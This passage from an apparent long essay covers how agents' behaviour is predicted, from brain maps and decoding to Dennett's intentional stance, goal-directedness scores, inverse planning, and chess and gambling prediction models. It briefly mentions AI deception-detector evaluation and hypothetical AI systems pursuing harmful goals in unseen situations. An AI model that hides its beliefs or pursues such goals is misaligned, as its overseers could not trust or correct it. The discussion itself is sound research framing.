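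The data consist of a map of the brain's wiring and recordings of its activity. To make a map, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map, of a tiny worm, to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030, which would still put the cost of mapping a human brain at roughly $100 billion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost up to $300 million for the images and $7 billion to $21 billion for checking the tracing by hand.

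Recording neural activity is further behind. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex by measuring calcium levels, and tens of thousands with methods fast enough to catch single electrical spikes. But as of 2025, nobody had recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Without such recordings, it is hard to know how the mapped neurons behave. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares a brain scan to the stored numbers in an artificial neural network, which are useless without the rules for running the network.

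The most complete work so far is on fruit flies. Researchers published a map of the 139,255 neurons in a female's brain in 2024, and in September 2026 they published a map of a male's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model, shown at a neuroscience conference that November, that connects fly wiring to a digital body. The team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that run down from the brain became active in a pattern like that of a living fly making similar movements. Activating those neurons artificially made the virtual fly turn.

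Behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, despite the worm's wiring. Many popular demonstrations have the same weakness. After the male map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of those whose code he could examine had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one said that it had learned a single music track and couldn't play others.

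Models of larger brains are based less closely on particular animals. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex at rest, including the flow of charged particles through the branches of its neurons. The simulation shows that computers can handle the scale, but it doesn't predict what a particular mouse will do next.

A successful brain emulation would be closer to Dennett's design stance than to his physical stance. Sandberg and Bostrom compare emulation to software that imitates an old computer by reproducing what the processor does with stored information, while ignoring the currents in its circuits. A brain emulation would likewise replace the molecules in a neuron with a rule for when it fires, and would be accurate only while the real neuron followed that rule. If a blood vessel burst in Maria's brain, an emulation that included only neurons would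 still predict that she goes to the bus stop. Predicting the burst would take physics, as with Dennett's alarm clock full of liquid helium.

### Predicting choices from brain recordings

Other researchers try to predict what people will do from their brain activity without modelling the whole brain. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked. A program that had learned each person's patterns of brain activity could predict which button they would choose up to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) got more accurate predictions from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients. Using 256 neurons, they could detect a coming decision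 to move with over 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients reported feeling the urge.

Newer methods can extract much more. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis were only imagining saying, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words and getting up to 74 per cent of the words right. But decoding what someone is thinking of saying now doesn't reveal what they will say in an hour.

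All of these programs learn which patterns of brain activity have accompanied which actions, and their predictions depend on the same brain continuing to work in the same way. Someone could similarly learn what the dial on an unfamiliar clock means by watching when the clock rings. The programs don't calculate the forces on anything, and the researchers supply the categories, such as "left button".

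The button experiment suits brain recordings because nobody has a reason to prefer one button to the other, so an observer who asks what a sensible person would do can only guess. Maria's movements are easier to predict from her beliefs and desires. At four o'clock, an observer who has read the office manager's email can predict where she will be ninety minutes later, whereas a brain recording made before she opens the email contains no information about the fallen tree.

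Recordings made outside the laboratory suggest that this matters. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of continuous recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people as they talked, slept and used their phones. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing. When they switched activities, the networks went through bursts of rapid, chaotic change. An observer relying on the recordings would therefore have the most trouble when someone starts doing something different, as Maria does when she reads that her train isn't running.

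## When describing something as an agent pays

A description in terms of beliefs and desires is useful only if it saves more bits than it takes to state, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Being short and fitting what happens isn't enough, because such a description of Dennett's lectern does both and still isn't useful.

### Patterns as short descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with six small pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed them all. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black, to make five black bars, but it also added noise by getting some of the dots wrong. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture, but nobody can see them in the noisiest, so readers have to rely on Dennett's account of how he made it.

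Sending a friend a picture by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message can describe the cleanest picture by giving the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so if nine dots were wrong, the exceptions would take about 90 bits and the rule would add a little more. Dennett borrows a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and says that a real pattern exists in some data if any description of them is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found it.

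The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, identifying all 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, far more than listing the whole picture. A better code could use the fact that three quarters of the dots follow the rule, but it would still need about 730 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the rule gives no information about the dots, so no code based on it will help. The bars are then no longer a real pattern in the picture, even though the program that printed it started with them.

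Someone could cheat by calling the noisiest picture "F" and sending only that letter. This works if the friend already has a list of the six pictures. But a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long. A rule that someone makes up to fit a single case similarly saves nothing once we count the bits needed to state it.

People often don't need an exact copy of a pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy pattern of bars. Jones predicts from the simple bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder on each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer because he has time to place more bets. Dennett thinks that predicting people from their beliefs and desires is like Jones's method. Astrologers also describe elaborate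 patterns, but Dennett points out that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

Dennett's test doesn't specify how much data we need before concluding that the things in our description exist. Two calculators might give the same answer to every sum, one by counting and the other by looking the answer up in a table. A description of either method would predict the answers equally well, so the answers can't show which method a calculator uses, though the time it takes to reply might. One proposed remedy is to examine the physical system too, and ask how short a program could translate its physical states into the states the description mentions. If the program has to be extremely long, the pattern comes more from the interpreter than from the system. This matters for claims about what goes on inside people, but a short and accurate description is enough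 for predicting what they will do.

### Gliders

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each square updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the square stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick. If any other number are on, it is off at the next tick.

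This is all the physics in the Life world. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, so anyone patient enough can be a Laplacean predictor.

A glider is a shape made of five squares that are on, and after four ticks the same shape reappears one square away diagonally. To find out where a lone glider will be after 4,000 ticks, someone applying the rule has to check about 25 squares at every tick, or 100,000 in all. Someone who knows how gliders move can divide 4,000 by four to find that it will be 1,000 squares away diagonally.

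The shortcut is riskier than the rule because it works only if nothing gets in the glider's way. A shape called an eater, for example, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Tracking gliders also means describing the world differently. Under the rule, squares only turn on and off and nothing moves, but a glider travels across the grid, made up of different squares as it goes.

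Mathematicians have shown that someone could build a general-purpose computer out of gliders, eaters and other such parts. One estimate is that a version that could also copy itself would take up about ten trillion squares. At a millimetre per square, the screen would be three kilometres wide. Such a computer could run a chess program. The screen would look like a haze of flickering dots, but someone who knew about the program could work out the best move for white and predict the pattern of gliders that stands for it, instead of calculating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction would fail if the program played badly or stray debris broke the machine.

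This supports Dennett's earlier reply to Nozick. The chess player's physics is one rule that a child can learn, so we can't be talking about its goals only because we don't fully understand its physics. Using its goals is still by far the easiest way to predict its next move.

### A walker on a grid

To count the saving in a smaller example, suppose a walker makes 20 moves on a 16-by-16 grid with walls between some squares. Each move is one square up, down, left or right, so recording a move takes two bits and recording the whole walk takes 40 bits.

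An observer thinks the walker is heading for a particular square. There are 256 squares, so naming one takes 8 bits. The walls are arranged so that there is always exactly one best move towards the goal, and the walker makes it 18 times out of 20. The observer uses a code that expects the best move 90 per cent of the time and divides the other 10 per cent equally among the other three directions. In an efficient code, an event with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so:

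- each best move costs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits
- each other move costs −log₂ (0.1/3), or about 4.9 bits
- the whole walk costs 8 + (18 × 0.15) + (2 × 4.9), or about 20.5 bits

Naming the goal roughly halves the length of the description, and would still shorten it slightly if the walker made only 14 of the predicted moves. A walker who chose directions at random would make about five of the predicted moves. Describing that walk with the same code would take over 80 bits, twice as many as listing the moves.

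The observer and the person receiving the description must both have a map of the walls. There are 480 places where a wall could separate two squares, so sending a map could take 480 bits. At a saving of about 19.5 bits a walk, it would take 25 walks to make up for those bits. People predicting each other rarely need to send such a map, because they already know a great deal about the world they share. The observer and the recipient also need a way to work out the best route, and the effort this takes isn't included in the count of bits.

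Suppose the walker sets out from the same place the next day. Someone who kept the list of 20 moves could predict that the walker will repeat them out of habit. If the walker does, the list will predict the second walk even better than the goal does, because the list includes the two odd moves.

The two predictions differ if someone builds a wall across the corridor that the walker entered on its eleventh move. A walker following the habit will walk into the wall, while one that wants to reach the goal will take another route. If that route has 24 moves, listing them takes 48 bits, but an observer who has already named the goal needs fewer than four more bits if the walker makes the best move every time.

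The observer also needs to know what the walker believes, because neither the goal nor the map alone shows which route the walker will try first. A walker that watched the builders should take the new route from the start, while one that didn't should go down the old corridor, find the wall and turn back.

### Inferring a goal from movements

So far the observer has simply guessed the walker's goal. Inverse planning is a systematic way to find it. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer doing inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would make them sensible, using Bayes' rule:

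P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that a walker has a particular goal, given its moves, is proportional to how likely those moves would be if it had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. This is the same calculation as counting bits, because the most probable goal gives the shortest description of the goal and the moves together.

Suppose the walker is equally likely to want the east door or the west door, and takes a step that is best for reaching the east door but not the west. With the 90 per cent code, this step is 27 times as likely if the walker wants the east door than if it wants the west, so the probability that it wants the east door rises from 50 to 96 per cent. After a second such step, the odds are 729 to 1. A step that is best for reaching both doors gives no information about which one the walker wants.

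In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) built a model that did this for figures moving around a simple simulated world. It inferred a figure's goal, then predicted what the figure would do in new situations or when its surroundings changed, as when someone moves a wall. The model reproduced several kinds of inference that infants make before they can talk, and its numerical predictions fitted those of adults in a new experiment. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe then compared several versions of the model with the judgements people made during an action and in hindsight.

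Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that people expect agents to plan approximately rationally, given their goals and beliefs. This assumption partly answers Stich's complaint that Dennett gave no rule for how far to depart from perfect rationality. In a model like this, researchers can represent the departure as a number, such as the 90 per cent in the grid example, and estimate it from behaviour. But this method assumes that mistakes are random, and many human mistakes aren't. If Maria walks to the station out of habit whenever she is tired, researchers who allow only for random mistakes may wrongly conclude that she wants to go there.

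Observers can also infer beliefs and goals together. If a colleague sees Maria walk to the station, read the notice and hurry back to the bus stop, he can infer that she had believed the trains were running, because she would have had no reason to walk to the station if she had known about the tree. He can also infer that she wants to get somewhere, since she would otherwise have had no reason to hurry back to the bus stop.

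These experiments count against the view that we predict others only from habits and roles. But a figure moving around a screen has no job or reputation, so people watching it know little about it except where it is heading. The results don't show how often people think about goals when they know more about whoever they are watching.

### Agents and devices

Inverse planning finds the goal that best explains the behavior of something the observer has already decided to treat as an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to test that decision. It treats a device as something that responds directly to its inputs and an agent as something that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It then uses Bayes' rule to compare the two explanations, starting with a probability of one half for each.

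Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. These had 24 combinations, which allowed about 280 trillion different fixed rules. Described as an agent, the triangle could want to reach any one of the four balloons, and could sometimes make mistakes. They averaged over all possible error rates instead of assuming a particular one. Doing the same in the example of the 20-move walk would raise the number of bits needed from 20.5 to about 23.

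In bits, the costs of describing the triangle's movements were as follows, with the lower number in each row marking the better description.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | 121 | 104 |
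| Headed for the magenta balloon, then switched to the green one | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

A rule about turning describes the triangle that followed walls more briefly than a desire to avoid them does. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon still counted as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would have been unlikely to get there. The triangle that changed course counted as an agent only if agents were allowed to change goals. If it had to keep one goal throughout, the agent description took 133 bits and the device description was shorter.

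The method gave the random triangle a 92 per cent chance of being a device, but this is misleading because the calculation compared just two descriptions. Listing 100 moves takes only 200 bits, so by Dennett's test neither description captured a pattern.

Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea to familiar cases. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would still have to explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, is easier to describe as an agent. One part of it could play well just by responding to the current board position, without looking ahead. Describing that part as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while describing its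 goal takes a few words.

The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a goal and a method for planning how to reach it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only a fixed amount to the description, for the planning method. But such a program would still be a description of an agent, even if it is called a device.

### A score for goal-directedness

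Agency may be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals when this helps us predict behaviour, and measure how much it helps. Their score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares a prediction based on a goal with a random guess:

score = average of [log P(action | goal) − log (1/n)]

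Here n is the number of available actions. To predict what something with a given goal would do, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they assume it behaves as randomly as it can while still being that successful, so they don't attribute any other preferences to it. They then use the level that best predicts what it does.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 on average, using natural logarithms. A random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from where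 the cheese is. Something that can't affect whether the goal comes about always gets zero.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a simulated grid where a figure tried to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as they made more of the figure's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal, even though the figure still moved as well as possible. More ways of moving would now reach the goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the figure was trying to. The score stayed high when their program instead searched for the goal that best explained the figure's behaviour. The figure always went to the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better.

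The score depends on what the researchers decide to measure. A mouse that wants to be near the wall may get a low score if they record only whether it finds cheese. They can also make the score meaninglessly high. If something always does the same thing in the same situation, they can say that its goal is to do exactly that, and it will get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

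### Too many goals fit

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved a general result of this kind. They connect any system with inputs and outputs to an environment that includes a signal for success. A system is optimal for that environment if no other system would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. They show that a system is deterministic, meaning that what has happened so far fixes its next output, if and only if its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in some environment. A deterministic thermostat or wall-follower therefore behaves optimally for some goal, and usually for many. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can divide systems in principle into agents and non-agents, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

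This result matters less once we count the bits needed to state the goal, because the theorem shows that a suitable goal exists but not that a short one does. If the only goal that fits a wall-follower is to make certain turns at certain places, stating that goal takes about as many bits as listing the turns.

However, short descriptions don't solve the whole problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person values. They model the person as a reward function, which describes those values, and a planner, which turns the values into actions and includes all the person's biases. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function could fit the person's behavior. For example, the person might care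 about nothing and just happen to act this way, or might value each action for its own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation won't be the simplest. Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour must together produce it, so they can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The two strange explanations add almost nothing to that description, while a realistic account of the person's values and biases adds a good deal.

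The walker on the grid may want to reach the goal square and be good at finding the way. Or it may want to avoid that square and be so bad at planning that it always does the opposite of what it should. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, and both predict the same moves in every maze, so moving the walls can't show which is true.

This doesn't matter for predicting the walker, but it matters a great deal for helping them, because a helper should open the door if one explanation is right and lock it if the other is. Armstrong and Mindermann consider AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Whatever such a system does, some possible set of values fits the person's behaviour and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. They conclude that the system needs assumptions about human values or reasoning that it can't get from observation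 alone. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can work out its beliefs from its choices. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) describes an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which one works. Researchers can vary the probability of that condition and find the point where the agent switches treatments. At that point, the agent must expect the two to do equally well, which gives an equation for how effective it thinks they are.

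Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we can usually assume an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Changing the text we give it might change what it believes, or might only lead it to play a role. In an ordinary conversation, we also can't compare the model's words with its actions, as we can when a person says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it. Smith and colleagues suggest that models acting as software agents may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict what they say.

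Even good evidence may not settle exactly what someone believes. Smith and colleagues describe a man who arrives at work without his keycard and says he left it at home. It may be unclear whether he believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but this usually makes no difference to anyone's predictions.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that two interpretations could differ in their predictions and still be equally good. Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both are usually right, and both treat their own failures as noise. They may disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or about something far more serious. If they are right about equally often when they disagree, and neither can find a way to improve his theory, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which theory describes her real beliefs.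 But such a balance is unusual, and in most cases observing more of Ella's behaviour would favour one theory or reveal how to combine the two.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. The paper asks whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants this piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and whether it would still want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for some can't do better than one wandering at random. The problem gets harder with two mice, because if one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly.

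Researchers could answer some of these questions by replacing the cheese with bread, or delaying the meal, and seeing what the mouse does. The grid without cheese is less of a problem for MacDermott and colleagues than it seems, since they say their score measures evidence of a goal and that a low score doesn't rule one out. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on which goals and actions the researchers choose to include. But once the researchers have chosen, how well a goal predicts the mouse's movements is a matter of fact, as Dennett said of beliefs.

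Looking inside the system may not avoid the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from the numbers inside each network which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This shows that different networks can do the same job in very different ways. But sorting data is very different from pursuing a goal, and the test used only the numbers inside the networks, not their activity while they worked.

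### From old situations to new ones

A goal can fit everything a system has done so far and still fail to predict what it will do next. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that someone has disconnected from a heater and connected to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. Before the change, you could predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming it wanted to keep the room at 20 degrees, but only because it controlled a heater.

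MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score has this weakness, since it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually encounters. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different surroundings. The researchers suggest looking for a system's true goals by changing its situation and seeing which goals still predict what it does. The wall across the walker's corridor is a test of this kind. It can rule out a fixed list of moves, but not every other goal that leads down the same corridors. If there has always been a lamp beside the walker's destination, the observer can't tell whether the walker wants the lamp or the square until someone moves the lamp.

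This is a difficulty for some arguments about the dangers of AI, which predict that a system will pursue a harmful goal in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Showing that the goal fits the system's past behaviour isn't enough to support such a prediction. Researchers should also test the agent description in new situations, since a good one should work there too, but they can't safely test every situation that matters. They therefore also need some reason to expect the pattern to continue, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or how its training shaped it.

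With people, we usually have better reasons. We have seen them cope with closed roads, broken lifts and cancelled trains, and they resemble us and each other in what they need and how they think. Maria's colleague may never have seen her deal with a fallen tree, but he has seen many parents find another way to fetch their children.

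## Belief-based and statistical prediction compared

Maria's colleague could expect her to find another way to the nursery because he knows what she wants, or because he has seen many parents do it. A statistical model also learns from examples, but it can fit millions of past choices without assuming that anyone wants or believes anything. Researchers have tested such models on chess games, gambles, psychology experiments and surveys, often comparing them with models that start from people's goals.

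### Chess

In chess, both players want to win and both can see the whole board, so a predictor has little to work out about what they want or know. Dennett advises expecting the opponent to make the best move, which computers can now find far more reliably than people. If this advice is sound, a strong chess program should also be good at guessing what people will play.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from the free chess website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. They made nine test sets, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, each with about 500,000 positions from 10,000 games. They left out the first five moves on each side, which people often play from memory, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

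Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, did so at most 46 per cent of the time. A random guess among thirty legal moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so a predictor who assumes that players want to win and know how does much better than chance. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained Maia, a network similar to Leela's, to predict the move a person would make, good or bad, using 12 million human games for each rating level. At their best, the Maia models were right 51 to 53 per cent of the time.

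Programmers usually weaken a chess program by limiting how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well Stockfish predicted players' moves at 15 different search depths. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level of player, including players they would easily beat. A weaker version might seem better suited to predicting a weak player, who wants to win as much as a grandmaster does but may never consider the sequence that makes a move best.

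Limiting a program's search produces mistakes unlike a person's. A program that searches five moves ahead checks everything within that range and nothing beyond it. A beginner may follow a ten-move plan he once read about and fail to notice that his opponent can take his queen next move. When the researchers had Maia explore possible continuations before answering, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each Maia model was also most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from, whereas one version of Leela was 40 per cent accurate for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike.

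This counts against using "expect the best move" to predict the exact move, but Dennett never claimed it could do that in most positions. When there was only one good move, all the models did better, as he would have expected, although Maia kept its lead over Leela. Maia was also better at predicting large mistakes. But Stockfish and Leela are poor stand-ins for belief-based prediction at its best, because they assume nearly perfect play. A fairer comparison would have used a model that allows for human error, as inverse planning does. We also can't tell from the scores whether Maia's network represents what players are trying to do.

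Later models have mostly extended Maia's approach. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate models with a single one for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which also models how long people think about their moves. It also notes that GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI isn't known to have trained specifically for chess, reliably produced humanlike moves. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) returns to psychology with a method that explicitly models how players think, and reports a 25 per cent improvement over Maia.

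### Choices between gambles

Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or toss a coin for $100. The coin toss pays $50 on average, but many people would take the $45. Theories of such choices usually give each gamble a value:

value = Σ u(xᵢ) × π(pᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ is its probability. The function u describes how much the person cares about the payoff, and π describes how much weight she gives to the probability. In expected utility theory, π leaves the probability unchanged. If u is the square root, the $45 is worth √45, or about 6.7, and the coin toss is worth half of √100, or 5, so she takes the $45. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, π can also distort the probabilities, for example by exaggerating small ones. That would help explain why people buy lottery tickets.

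Both theories express desires and beliefs as numbers. Psychologists estimate these numbers from people's choices, while Dennett asks what a sensible agent ought to want.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people chose between the two gambles in each of 9,831 pairs. Earlier studies had all used fewer than 300 pairs. Participants knew they would receive real money for one of their choices. The researchers used neural networks to find the best u and π for each theory, fitting them to about 9,000 pairs and testing them on the other thousand or so. They also trained an unconstrained network, which could combine the payoffs and probabilities of the two gambles in any way. The table shows how often each model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

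| Model | Agreed with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Expected utility theory improves on that by 31 percentage points, and the best network by 35. These percentages understate the network's advantage, because a model can favour the right gamble and still misjudge how many people chose it. When Peterson and colleagues measured that error, the biggest improvement came from letting the value of each gamble depend on the alternative, which neither classic theory allows.

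They used what they had learned to build the mixture of theories in the table. It has two versions of u and two of π, and how it combines them depends on both gambles. One version of u makes losses count for more than gains of the same size, as in prospect theory. The mixture predicted about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

With only as many problems as earlier researchers had used, theories devised by people tended to beat the neural networks, but the neural networks overtook them as the data grew.

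A 2018 competition, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), showed how useful theory is when data are scarce. Teams had 210 choice problems to learn from and had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. They submitted twenty models. The organisers scored each model by estimating how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

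The winner, which combined psychological theory with machine learning, scored 23.7. A model that used only theory came second with 22.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The one entry that used no psychological theory came 16th, with 15.2. Differences in the teams' skill could explain some of that gap, but when Plonsky and colleagues removed either kind of psychological information from the winning model, its predictions got worse.

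Both of the top entries relied on a theory called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that BEAST scores a gamble by adding its expected value, the average of one to three imagined outcomes, and random noise. The person may imagine outcomes according to their actual probabilities, treat them all as equally likely, consider only whether she would win or lose, or expect the worst. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that this simple method reproduces 14 well-documented oddities in how people choose.

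BEAST's success fits poorly with Dennett's description of our knowledge of people's quirks as "laid over" a framework of rationality. Prospect theory fits that description well because it starts from expected utility and distorts it, whereas BEAST includes the quirks from the start. On problems where people hadn't yet seen any results of their choices, BEAST scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. But BEAST still relies on goals and beliefs, since it assumes that people want money and have a rough idea of which gamble pays more.

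Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST on its own predicted less accurately than their best network once there was enough data. But theory still seems to help when data is plentiful. In the final version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) test BEAST-GB, the winning combination, which gives BEAST's predictions to a machine-learning program that can correct them. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than dozens of psychological models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also worked well in experimental settings that were missing from its training data.

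Belief-based prediction is easier in these experiments than it usually is because the researchers tell participants the odds, so nobody has to work out what a participant has noticed or been told. The researchers also mostly predict what proportion of a group will choose each option, which hides differences between individuals.

Beliefs matter more when the result depends on someone else's choice. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network again predicted choices better than the leading theories. Using an interpretable version of the network, they found that people's ability to choose well and to reason about the other player depended on the game's complexity. Assuming that people are equally rational in every game will therefore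 lead to wrong predictions.

### One model for many experiments

Each of these models does only one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model designed to predict what people will do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made over ten million choices.

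The main test used a tenth of the participants, whose data had been held back from training. Centaur received the transcript of each person's choices so far and had to give probabilities for the next one. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama.

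Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama came close to those models without any training on the experiments, so ordinary text evidently contains a lot of information about how people choose.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. In one familiar task, people choose between spaceships that usually fly to different planets, where they look for treasure. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. In a task with three options, where the closest training tasks had two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. There was no specialised model for comparison.

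Critics soon questioned whether Centaur's predictions depended on the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests in which experimenters removed the instructions, removed everything except the letters standing for people's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still generally did better than the specialised models had done with the real tasks.

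It could do this by relying on people's habits. Someone who has pressed J on eight of the last ten turns is quite likely to press it again, whatever the experiment is about. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that Centaur's success may not depend on the tasks it was supposed to model.

The order to output J is a weaker test than it seems. The transcript still included the person's real choices, and an observer who saw someone pressing other keys would sensibly conclude that this person wasn't following the order. Predicting people from their past choices is also legitimate, as Andrews emphasises in arguing for pluralism. The version with nothing but letters is more damaging, because if Centaur can beat the specialised models without knowing what the task is, then beating them is no evidence that it understands the task. The magic carpet result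 is also weak evidence of understanding, because people's habits of repeating and switching could easily be the same in both stories.

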